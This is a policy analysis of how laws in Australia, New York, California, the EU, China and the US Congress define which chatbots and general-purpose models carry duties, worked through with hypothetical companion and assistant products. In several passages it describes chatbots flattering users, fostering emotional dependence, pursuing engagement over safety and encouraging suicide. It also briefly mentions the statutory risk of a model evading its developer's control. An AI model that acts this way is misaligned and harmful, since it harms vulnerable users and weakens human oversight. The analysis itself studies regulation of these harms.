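A legislature can address the harm from companion chatbots without defining the term. Australia's new law applies to online services of almost every kind. New York's second chatbot law restricts particular behaviours in any chatbot. The EU's AI Act lists uses that carry extra duties, and draft rules in China required a safety assessment once a service reached a certain number of users. Several American laws make duties depend on the user's age. These approaches avoid arguments over phrases such as "social needs", but each has its own boundary that is hard to draw.

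### By service: Australia's Digital Duty of Care

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November 2026. A duty of care is a general legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, without a fixed list of what those steps are. Online services must "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment", as quoted in Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). They must protect users from seriously harmful material and conduct, make sure their own features do not cause harm, and assess their risks every year. The September draft limited the duty to what is "reasonably practicable", according to the law firm Mallesons' commentary *Digital duty of care* (2026). The new duty replaces the industry codes that services follow today.

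The law clearly covers chatbots. The Australian Government's May paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), lists many generative AI services among those the government meant to cover, alongside social media, messaging apps, games and hosting companies. *Australia chatbot liability* (Called It, 2026) reports that one section of the law covers services that use an internet connection to generate material with AI. Product A and Product B both do this, so neither operator would gain by disputing whether its product is a companion.

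The airline's bot and the algebra tutor generate material with AI too. Communications Minister Anika Wells said that the law doesn't cover low-risk services, and gave the websites of a café and a bookkeeper as examples (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). By the same reasoning, the airline's bot would probably be exempt. The tutor is harder to classify because its users are children and it stores information about them.

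The developer of the model that Product A uses probably has no duty under the September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026). The draft placed the duty on people responsible for online services, and a developer that only published the model file does not run an online service.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, proposed an amendment that deals with companionship directly by adding a type of chatbot behaviour to the bill's list of harms. The government accepted it in October. It covers chatbot behaviour that imitates emotional closeness and also leads a child to depend on it "in place of human relationships", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which takes the text from the Guardian. The behaviour must meet both conditions, so the amendment is narrower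 than Stan's summary of it as a bar on building emotional intimacy with children. A chatbot that calls itself a 14-year-old's best friend while urging her to see her other friends might meet only the first. ChatGPT's reply to the tester whose friends thought she talked to it too much came closer to meeting both. The amendment does not stop children from using chatbots, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes.

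Adults who become dependent on a chatbot would have to rely on the draft's general wording. UTS (2026) observed that the draft defined a safe online environment narrowly, in terms of harmful content and conduct. That commentary was about risks to democracy, but the definition may also fit poorly when a lonely adult withdraws from other people over a year and no single message is harmful.

The maximum fine is A$109.2 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. The percentage applies to companies that earn more than about A$2.2 billion a year, which may include Product B's operator. If Product A earned A$50 a year from each of its 400,000 users, its revenue would be A$20 million, and the maximum fine would be more than five times that. A court need not impose the maximum, but a small operator risks a much larger fine relative to its revenue.

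People can also sue, individually or in groups. The original framework gave individuals no dedicated right to compensation, according to Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University quoted in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026). According to Called It, people who sue must show that the provider failed in its duty and that the failure substantially contributed to their harm. A single harmful conversation does not prove a breach. Courts can award damages, including for distress, and the deadline for suing is the person's 21st birthday or six years after the harm, whichever is later. But proving that a chatbot contributed to a particular person's decline will be hard, for the same reasons it is hard to prove in surveys.

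The duty and the right to sue both begin 12 months after Royal Assent, the formal step that turns a bill into law, so neither can start before late November 2027. Opposition leader Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the law if he wins the 2028 election, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026).

When a law sets its boundary by service, lawyers argue less about who has a duty and more about what the duty requires. Product A's operator knows that it must act, but it cannot tell from the phrase "appropriate action" whether it has to switch off memory for teenagers or only let them switch it off themselves. Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, complained of "undefined concepts of harm". Her objection has some merit until the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, publishes guidance on chatbots.

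### By feature: New York's S9051B

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) on 28 October 2026. The law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, restricts twelve kinds of chatbot behaviour for users under 18. It applies to any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That includes Product B, which the state's 2025 law on AI companions probably doesn't cover. The 2025 law remains in force.

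The twelve behaviours fall into five groups. The last column draws on the tests and studies of general assistants described earlier.

| Group | What the law restricts | Whether general assistants do it |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as a person or friend | Suggesting that it is human, alive or has emotions; implying a personal, professional or authority relationship; misleading children about being a machine; other simulated companionship that the attorney general adds by regulation | Sometimes |
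| Emotional manner | Personal opinions or emotional appeals; flattery or sycophancy; unprompted questions or remarks about feelings | Often |
| Memory | Using health or personal details from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Yes, if memory is on |
| Pursuit of engagement | Output that puts engagement ahead of safety guardrails | Alleged in lawsuits |
| Dangerous content | Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help; sexual content | Less often, since developers try to block it |

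Most of what the first three groups describe is ordinary behaviour for an assistant. For example, a court could well call a model sycophantic if it endorses users' actions as readily as the models Cheng and colleagues tested.

Regulating features solves one problem with defining companion chatbots. An operator that stops its chatbot from asking unprompted emotional questions may no longer be covered by New York's 2025 law at all. The same change meets only part of what S9051B requires, and the restrictions on flattery and memory still apply.

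The law also affects products that people wouldn't call companions. It has no exemption for games, and it restricts output suggesting that the chatbot is a "real or fictional individual or character" who is human. The fantasy blacksmith would break this rule by greeting a 15-year-old in character. The algebra tutor might break the rule on professional relationships by calling itself the pupil's teacher. The airline's bot is exempt only if it is "unable to respond" on other topics, which will be hard to achieve if it is built on a general-purpose model.

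The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which objected to an earlier version of the bill, argued that companies might withdraw educational tools, and that this would most hurt poorer students who use them instead of private tutors. This worry is reasonable for an open-ended tutor, but much of it would disappear if the law exempted tools that stick to a curriculum, as Washington's does.

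#### Strict wording and its side effects

A feature is unsafe if it produces the restricted output "at any point" in an interaction. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports the Future of Privacy Forum's concern that a single unexpected reply might be a violation. By contrast, California's Adam's Law generally requires reasonable measures, and a claimant in Australia has to prove more than one bad conversation.

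The difference matters at Product B's scale. Suppose it sends 10 million replies a week to children in New York and one in 100,000 is flattering, which makes 100 flattering replies a week. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, so if a court counted each flattering reply as a separate violation, the maximum would be $2.5 million a week.

The law also does not define flattery. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an earlier draft restricted only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, and that legislators dropped that condition. The Forum's example is a chatbot that tells a child it is proud of them for disclosing something, which a good counsellor might also say.

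The rule on memory could make some conversations more dangerous. In another of the Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The rule may prevent the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn them. Similarly, if a teenager hints at suicide over several days, a chatbot can connect the hints only by using the earlier conversations. Read literally, the rule forbids this, because the hints concern the user's mental health and came from earlier sessions. An exception for using memory to protect the user would fix both cases.

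S9051B places its duties on the operator. This makes sense for memory and persona but less so for flattery, much of which comes from the model's training. Product A's operator would be liable for a tendency it may be unable to remove, while the developer that rewarded flattery in training would have no duties under the bill.

### By listed use: the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, imposes detailed duties on a list of "high-risk" uses, requires disclosure for some other systems, and leaves most of the rest alone. It sets separate duties for general-purpose models.

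The disclosure rule requires the provider of a companion product to design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is already obvious. Product A could satisfy the rule with one sentence on its first screen. The rule does little about emotional attachment, which seldom depends on users mistaking the AI for a person.

The ban on harmful manipulation is potentially much stronger, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. To apply it to a companion app, a regulator would have to establish several things:

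1. The app uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose Product A sends a user the message "I've been crying since you left" whenever she tries to cancel her subscription. The message is plainly manipulative and may make her stay, but paying for another month is probably not a significant harm. Giving up her friends over the following year would be, but the regulator would have to trace that to the messages. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. It would protect a child more clearly than a lonely adult, because loneliness is not listed, although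 a lawyer could try to argue that it is a social situation.

The high-risk list covers areas such as education, employment, policing and access to essential services, but not companionship. It also includes systems that recognise emotions from biometric data, so a companion that infers a user's mood from their face or voice would probably qualify as high-risk, while one that infers it from typed words would not.

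A single amendment listing companion products as high-risk would impose all three of the duties in dispute, because providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test before release and monitor afterwards. But the European Commission cannot easily make that amendment alone. It can add uses only within areas already on the list, and companionship does not obviously belong to any of them. Adding a new area would require ordinary legislation, agreed by the European Parliament and the member states.

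Adding "companionship" to the list would also bring back the weakness of purpose-based definitions. The Act usually judges a system by its intended purpose, which depends on the provider's own instructions and marketing. Product A would be high-risk, but the provider of Product B could cite advertisements about recipes and spreadsheets to argue that its product isn't intended for companionship. To cover Product B, legislators would have to base the entry on foreseeable use.

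In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would postpone the high-risk duties. This would not affect most companion products, which do not have those duties. The same month, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media.

### By age: knowing that a user is a child

Many chatbot laws give extra protection to children, so the operator's duties depend on what it knows about the user. California's first companion law, SB 243, required break reminders and limits on sexual content only when the operator knew that a user was a minor. This rule protects privacy because users don't have to prove their age, but it also gives the operator a reason not to ask. If Product A's sign-up page never requests a date of birth, its operator may know of very few children among its 400,000 users.

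Adam's Law, which California's governor signed on 10 September 2026, reverses this. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that these age checks will mostly work through phones. Under a separate California law, the operating system asks for the user's age when someone sets up an account and tells each app whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. The law then treats the app's developer as knowing the user's age range. This method is inexpensive and reveals little about the user, but a child who borrows a parent's tablet will look like an adult.

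A website does not receive that signal, so its operator must use age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or verifying whether a user is a child. California's proposed regulations allow facial analysis, government identification, and cryptographic techniques that confirm only whether someone is a minor, but not a box that users tick to say they are 18.

New York's S9051B reaches a similar result in a confusing way. It defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18, which sounds like SB 243. But an operator may provide the restricted features only if the user is not a covered minor *and* the operator has used an approved method to establish this. An operator that doesn't know a user's age meets the first condition but not the second. The Business Council complained that the two standards conflict. In practice, the second is stricter, so every user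 gets the children's version until the operator has checked their age.

Under Adam's Law, an operator that identifies and excludes children only has to check users' ages and publish how it does so. Product A's operator might well choose this, because redesigning the app for teenagers would cost more than losing them. Product B's operator probably would not, since children use it for homework. It could instead give everyone the protected version, or check ages and run two versions.

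#### What age checks cost

Any method of estimating age will make mistakes. Suppose Product B has 10 million users in a state, a tenth of them under 18, and its method misclassifies 5 per cent of each group. It would treat 50,000 children as adults and 450,000 adults as children. The adults could correct the mistake by showing identification, so the burden of proving age would fall mostly on adults, whom the law is not meant to protect.

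The privacy risk is unusually high for companion chatbots, because people tell them things they tell nobody else. A record that connects a passport to a year of such conversations would be valuable to a blackmailer. It might also still exist after the company is gone. *Called It* reported in November that 42 state attorneys general were challenging an auction of Character.AI chats in the company's bankruptcy.

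S9051B limits the danger by requiring operators to delete the information they collect for an age check immediately afterwards, except what the law requires them to keep. Operators must also offer at least one method that does not depend on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to them. These are good rules, although users can't easily confirm that operators follow them. Product A's operator might otherwise know users only by a nickname, so even a well-run check would be a real loss of anonymity.

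#### The adults these laws leave out

The more serious objection to a boundary based on age is that adults also come to harm. Jonathan Gavalas, whose family is suing Google, was 36. The four-week ChatGPT study, in which heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent, included only adults.

In the Pew surveys, about 10 per cent of American adults and 12 per cent of those aged 13 to 17 use chatbots for emotional support. The country has roughly 265 million adults and 21 million people in that age group, so this is about 26 million adults and 2.5 million teenagers. A law that protected only children would leave out about ten of these adults for every teenager it covered.

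Legislators still have reasons to treat children differently. Children have less experience of relationships, and most people accept that the state may protect a 14-year-old from choices that it should leave to a 40-year-old. An adult who wants a flattering companion and knows what it is has a fair claim to be left alone. This reasoning justifies different rules on persona and romance, but not dropping duties that protect adults without restricting their choices, such as testing whether the chatbot recognises a suicidal user.

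Laws that presume everyone is a child protect some adults by accident. If Product B's operator decided age checks were not worth the trouble, it would remove the restricted features for all its users in New York. But if it offered the features to anyone who proved their age, the adults who did so would probably include those most attached to the chatbot, who may be at the greatest risk.

### By size: user thresholds in China's draft measures

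China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on human-like AI interaction services in December 2025. They covered services that imitate a human's personality and way of communicating and interact with users emotionally. Product A clearly meets that description. Product B might, depending on how much emotional interaction a regulator requires.

Under the draft, providers had to carry out a safety assessment when a service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Product A has 400,000 monthly users, so it would need an assessment however few people had registered. A company should check these thresholds against the final measures before relying on them.

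The draft also required an assessment, whatever the service's size, when an operator launched a human-like service, added human-like functions or made a major change with new technology. Product A would therefore need one assessment at launch and another as it grew. This is a sensible use of a threshold, because a product can become more dangerous as its audience changes, even if the operator leaves it alone.

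Using size to decide who has any duty at all is harder to defend. The main argument for it is cost. The $200,000 testing programme considered earlier would cost an app with 5,000 users $40 per user. Most apps that small could not afford it, and some of them are harmless.

But a small app can be as dangerous to each user as a large one, or more dangerous if its operator has no safety staff. At the rate OpenAI reported, an app just under the 100,000 threshold would have about 150 users a month who express suicidal thoughts or intent. An operator could also stay below the threshold by splitting its product. For example, Product A's company could release five apps, each with one character and 80,000 monthly users. A drafter can prevent this by adding together the users of all apps that share an owner or a model.

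The level of the threshold matters as much as the decision to use one. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, reserves its strictest duties for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That threshold might include Product B but would exclude every companion app of Product A's size. China's threshold of 100,000 would include both. A legislature could reasonably require a crisis protocol and a basic risk assessment from every service, and outside audits only from those above a threshold.

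### The free-speech dispute

Critics in Australia and the United States say these laws will censor lawful speech. Taylor called the Australian bill a "blank check for political censorship". The opposition said in the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form* that the draft gave politicians sweeping powers over news and debate. The US ambassador, David Brat, warned that vaguely defined harms and large fines would lead platforms to remove lawful speech. This concern makes more sense for a social network, where people publish political views, than for a chatbot that tells a child it loves her. In Australia the argument is also mainly political rather than legal, because the constitution protects political communication but contains no general right to free speech.

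In the United States the objection could defeat a law in court, because the First Amendment limits how government can regulate speech. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says that S9051B's vague language raises First Amendment concerns, according to Brinsa. The objection is that restrictions on opinions, flattery and emotional appeals restrict words because of what they express, and that age checks make adults identify themselves before they can read lawful material.

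Supporters of the laws reply that a chatbot is a product, and that a rule about how a company designs it is like a rule about seat belts. The most relevant ruling let Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies proceed in May 2025. The judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product, but only where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. But she accepted that the company could raise its users' right to receive speech. The case settled, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning.

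Courts have said more about related technologies, with mixed results. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, and held that a state cannot create new categories of forbidden speech for children. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check ages. That decision relied on the state's established power to keep sexual material from children, and states have no such history of restricting flattery. Also in 2025, a federal appeals court let California enforce most of its limits on addictive social media feeds while a challenge continued, but blocked a rule about displaying the number of "likes". It declined to rule on the age checks, which Adam's Law relies on for websites, because they had not yet taken effect.

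The distinction between design and ideas affects New York's twelve features differently. The rule on memory concerns what data the system uses, so it looks like a rule about design. The restriction on sexual material has the strongest precedent. A ban on claiming to be human resembles consumer protection law, which has long forbidden sellers to deceive people about what they are selling. The restrictions on flattery and personal opinions are much more open to legal challenge, because nobody can tell whether a chatbot has broken them without judging what it said. If a 16-year-old asks whether a poem is good and the chatbot says yes, the violation is the answer itself.

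The Australian amendment would raise some of the same difficulty if an American state copied it, since intimacy is expressed largely through words. But it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot also fosters dependence, which ties the rule to harm. New York's legislators removed a similar link when they dropped the condition that a chatbot put flattery ahead of safety, which made the law harder to defend.

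A state could reduce the risk further by regulating how companies build chatbots without regulating individual replies. For example, it could require companies to measure sycophancy before release and to stop rewarding it in training. Such a rule would look much more like a product standard, but for Product A it would work only if the law also applied to the company that trained the model.

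## Deciding which general-purpose models are covered

A rule about how companies train models would help Product A's users only if it bound the developer of the model the app uses. No legislature could sensibly bind every developer, because people have published hundreds of thousands of models, many of them student projects or small adaptations of other models. Existing laws therefore select models or developers, mostly by training compute and money, and limit the duties to certain kinds of harm. Nearly all of these laws exclude Product A's model because it was trained with too little compute. Product B's model is well within their scope, but its developer's duties mostly concern disasters rather than harm to lonely users.

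### Compute, revenue and designation

Nearly every developer of a general-purpose model has some duties under the EU's AI Act, such as documenting the model and adopting a copyright policy. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from much of the documentation. The duties to assess risks, test the model and report serious incidents apply only to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, and may argue that its model is an exception.

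The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. It considers factors such as the model's size, its benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high market impact because of its reach once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could therefore designate a fairly small model that many apps rely on.

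California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, gives regulators no such power to designate models. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers of these models must publish a short report with each new model, including its intended uses. The main duty, to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, applies only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

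New York now uses the same numbers. The RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, originally applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their largest models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and agreed on changes with the legislature. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which also gave the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make detailed rules, according to the same law firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

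New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a commentary by the law firm Wiley, gives the act's threshold as 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since passed a broadly similar law.

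| Law | Training compute | Money | Designation of smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | No test | Yes, by the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the main duties | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the main duties | Not in the act's definition |

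A revenue test exempts young companies that could not afford a compliance department, but a company's ability to pay for safety work is only loosely related to its need to do that work.

### Applying the thresholds to the two products

As a rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses about two of them to make a prediction, multiplying each parameter by a number and adding the result to a total. It uses the other four to work out how each parameter contributed to the error.

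The model underlying Product A took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is 63 per cent of the EU's threshold and about 6 per cent of California's and New York's. The operator's fine-tuning adds only about 0.01 per cent to the total. The developer's revenue makes no difference because a company has to meet the compute threshold first, so even one of the world's richest companies would have no duties for this model under SB 53.

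Product B's model, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, exceeds the EU's threshold by a factor of 50 and the American ones by a factor of five. The product has 500 million weekly users, so its developer very probably meets the revenue test too.

Small changes in training can move a model across the EU's threshold. If the developer of Product A's model had trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, it would have crossed the threshold, though users might hardly notice the difference in conversation. A model's design can also keep it below the threshold. Some models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the calculation. A model with a trillion parameters that activates 40 billion at a time would need 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is fewer than Product A's model needed, even though it would have 14 times as many parameters.

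In the best-known case, Adam Raine used GPT-4o, which may fall between the European and American thresholds. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, but rough outside estimates put it between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. If these are right, California's law on powerful models would not have applied to GPT-4o even if legislators had passed the law years earlier.

### Why a single death falls outside the American laws

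SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
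- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that encourages one teenager to die by suicide doesn't come close to meeting this definition. A much larger number of deaths wouldn't meet it either if they resulted from separate conversations. If Product B seriously harmed 50,000 of the people who confide in it, each case would be a separate incident.

One bad update, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, could reasonably count as a single incident however many people it affects, but it would still have to fit the list. Flattery is not a weapon or an escape from control, and although encouraging suicide is a crime in California, it is generally a separate crime from murder.

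SB 53 helps a little with companionship. When Product B's developer releases a new model, it has to publish the model's intended uses. If those include personal conversation, the developer will find it harder to claim later that nobody expected people to confide in the model. The law doesn't require the developer to test the model for that use.

Legislators had good reasons for setting the threshold so high. A law about weapons and cyberattacks needs specialist regulators and a few well-resourced companies, and adding every kind of consumer harm would have made it much harder to pass. As a result, Product B's developer has extensive duties regarding its model, but none requires it to examine how talking to the model every night for six months affects a person.

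### Whether emotional dependence is a systemic risk in the EU

The EU's rules are less clear on this point. They rely on a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The part on dangerous models, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

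The chapter describes harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" that targets "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". It can involve persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, particularly over several turns of conversation and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

Much of this fits Product B. Its conversations run for months, it tailors its replies to what it remembers about each user, and 50 million people are surely a large population. But "strategic" and "targeting" imply that someone, or perhaps the model itself, is aiming at an effect, and a model that learned to flatter people because they rated flattering answers highly has no obvious strategy. The argument that Product B fits would be stronger if the developer had rewarded the model for keeping people talking and knew that some of them were becoming dependent. Even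 then, the chapter's examples of what manipulation might damage are democratic processes and fundamental rights, so its drafters were probably thinking more of propaganda than of friendship with a chatbot.

Dependence could also enter an assessment another way. Besides the four fixed risks, developers must consider others that might be systemic, and the chapter gives risks to "public mental health" as an example. To count as systemic, a risk must have three characteristics:

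1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market.
3. That impact can spread at scale through the products that use the model.

Product B's size makes the second and third fairly easy to establish. The first is a serious obstacle, because much weaker models can also keep someone company. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, training for warmth caused more errors in models of several sizes, which suggests that at least this part of the problem isn't confined to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting also urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to "the frontier of capabilities".

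The best reply is that newer models may cause a kind of dependence that older ones could not, because they remember more, speak more naturally and notice a user's mood. This is plausible, but the developer or the Commission would need evidence that dependence grows with capability. For now, a developer could reasonably include dependence in its assessment, and the Commission would have trouble punishing a developer that left it out.

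Developers that follow the chapter must report an incident if their model's involvement led to even one person's death or to serious harm to someone's mental health. They must also take these reports into account when they reassess the model. A series of reported suicides could therefore lead a developer to examine dependence even if it had originally left the subject out, but only after users had come to harm.

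The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The duties had already applied to new models for a year, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the Commission could not yet demand information, examine models or order recalls. It can now also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, such as GPT-4o, into compliance. By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have publicly raised companionship or dependence with any developer under these rules.

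### The federal bills of late 2026

Congress has not passed a law on powerful models, but it had three substantial proposals before it in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

#### The FRONTIER Act

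Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. That version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), starts at 10²⁶ operations and counts any later fine-tuning by the developer towards the total. It then sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

| Group | Revenue | AI spending | Examples of duties |
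|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developers | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developers | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also undergo assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte said that tying coverage to heavy investment in AI research lets smaller innovators build technology without "unnecessary federal red tape". The spending test identifies companies that can afford an audit. But the duties apply only to developers that meet both tests, so a developer that had spent $5 billion on training but not yet sold anything would be exempt.

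The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the same single-incident requirement. The definition therefore leaves out the death of an individual user. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software unless the model materially contributed. A developer whose model ran inside a companion app could use that clause to blame the app's persona and memory.

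The regulator could raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The bill's drafters evidently expected ordinary models to cross the compute threshold as computing became cheaper. They did not provide for smaller models turning out to be dangerous.

Trahan published an outline of a revised version in November. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. They report that Obernolte had not formally joined it.

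#### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. His press release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes its subject as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". A separate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, which Schiff is sponsoring with the Republican senator John Curtis, covers children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. In *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*, published by his office, Curtis cites "unhealthy emotional dependence" as one of the dangers. Schiff is thus proposing separate laws for powerful models and children's chatbots, much as California and New York have done.

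Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, the strictest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. Those standards could in principle cover a model's behaviour towards vulnerable users. But the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents the bill as a response to threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, so a regulator would probably start with those.

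The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In ordinary legal usage, a third party is someone other than the company and its customer. If an AI agent broke into a stranger's bank account, the stranger could presumably sue. A user who became dependent on a chatbot would be the customer, so the clause might not help him. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

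| Proposal | Models covered | Harm to an individual user | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties limited by revenue and spending | Does not count as catastrophic risk | Blocked in three areas |
| FRONTIER Act, November outline | Frontier models | Unclear | Survive |
| MONITOR Act | The most advanced models | Not the main target; a separate bill covers children | Survive |
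| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models | Possible under future standards; liability clause may not reach users | Survive |

If Congress set thresholds like those in the existing laws, all of these proposals would cover Product B's model but not Product A's.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

All companion chatbot laws in force in the United States are state laws, so a federal law that preempts (overrides) them could remove duties without replacing them. Congress can preempt state laws by statute, but a president cannot do so by executive order. An order can, however, direct officials to sue states or withhold money from them.

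Supporters of preemption have tried both methods. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the main events:

- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money.
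- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July 2026 the first FRONTIER Act proposed to stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.
- In November 2026 Trahan's outline turned that clause into "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive.

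The December 2025 order also told officials that the federal law they recommended should not override state child-safety laws. This exception matters because most duties on companion chatbots are about children, but it may not preserve duties that protect adults.

The industry's main argument is about cost. The trade group CCIA estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The underlying complaint, that there is too much state legislation to follow, is more persuasive than the estimate. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and passed 131, and Product A's operator would need a lawyer just to keep track of them.

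A federal clause that overrides only state laws on developers also affects whom states can bind. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft that circulated in June 2026, concentrated on the developers of powerful models and left most companies that use them outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). For three years, it would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate model development, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. A state could still have made Product A's operator write a crisis protocol, but it probably could not have required model developers to stop rewarding flattery in training. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because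 of its "sweeping preemption."

Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that a clause in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, meant to override state laws on catastrophic risk, might also affect laws on the safety of patients and consumers. For example, if a state required an outside audit of how large chatbots treat suicidal users, Product B's operator could argue that it is an "AI developer" and that the audit is a new obligation on it. Product A's operator, which trained no frontier model, would have a weaker argument, so the largest company might escape a duty that bound the smallest. The group also objected that the override would begin immediately, while the federal system of private assessors would take years to build.

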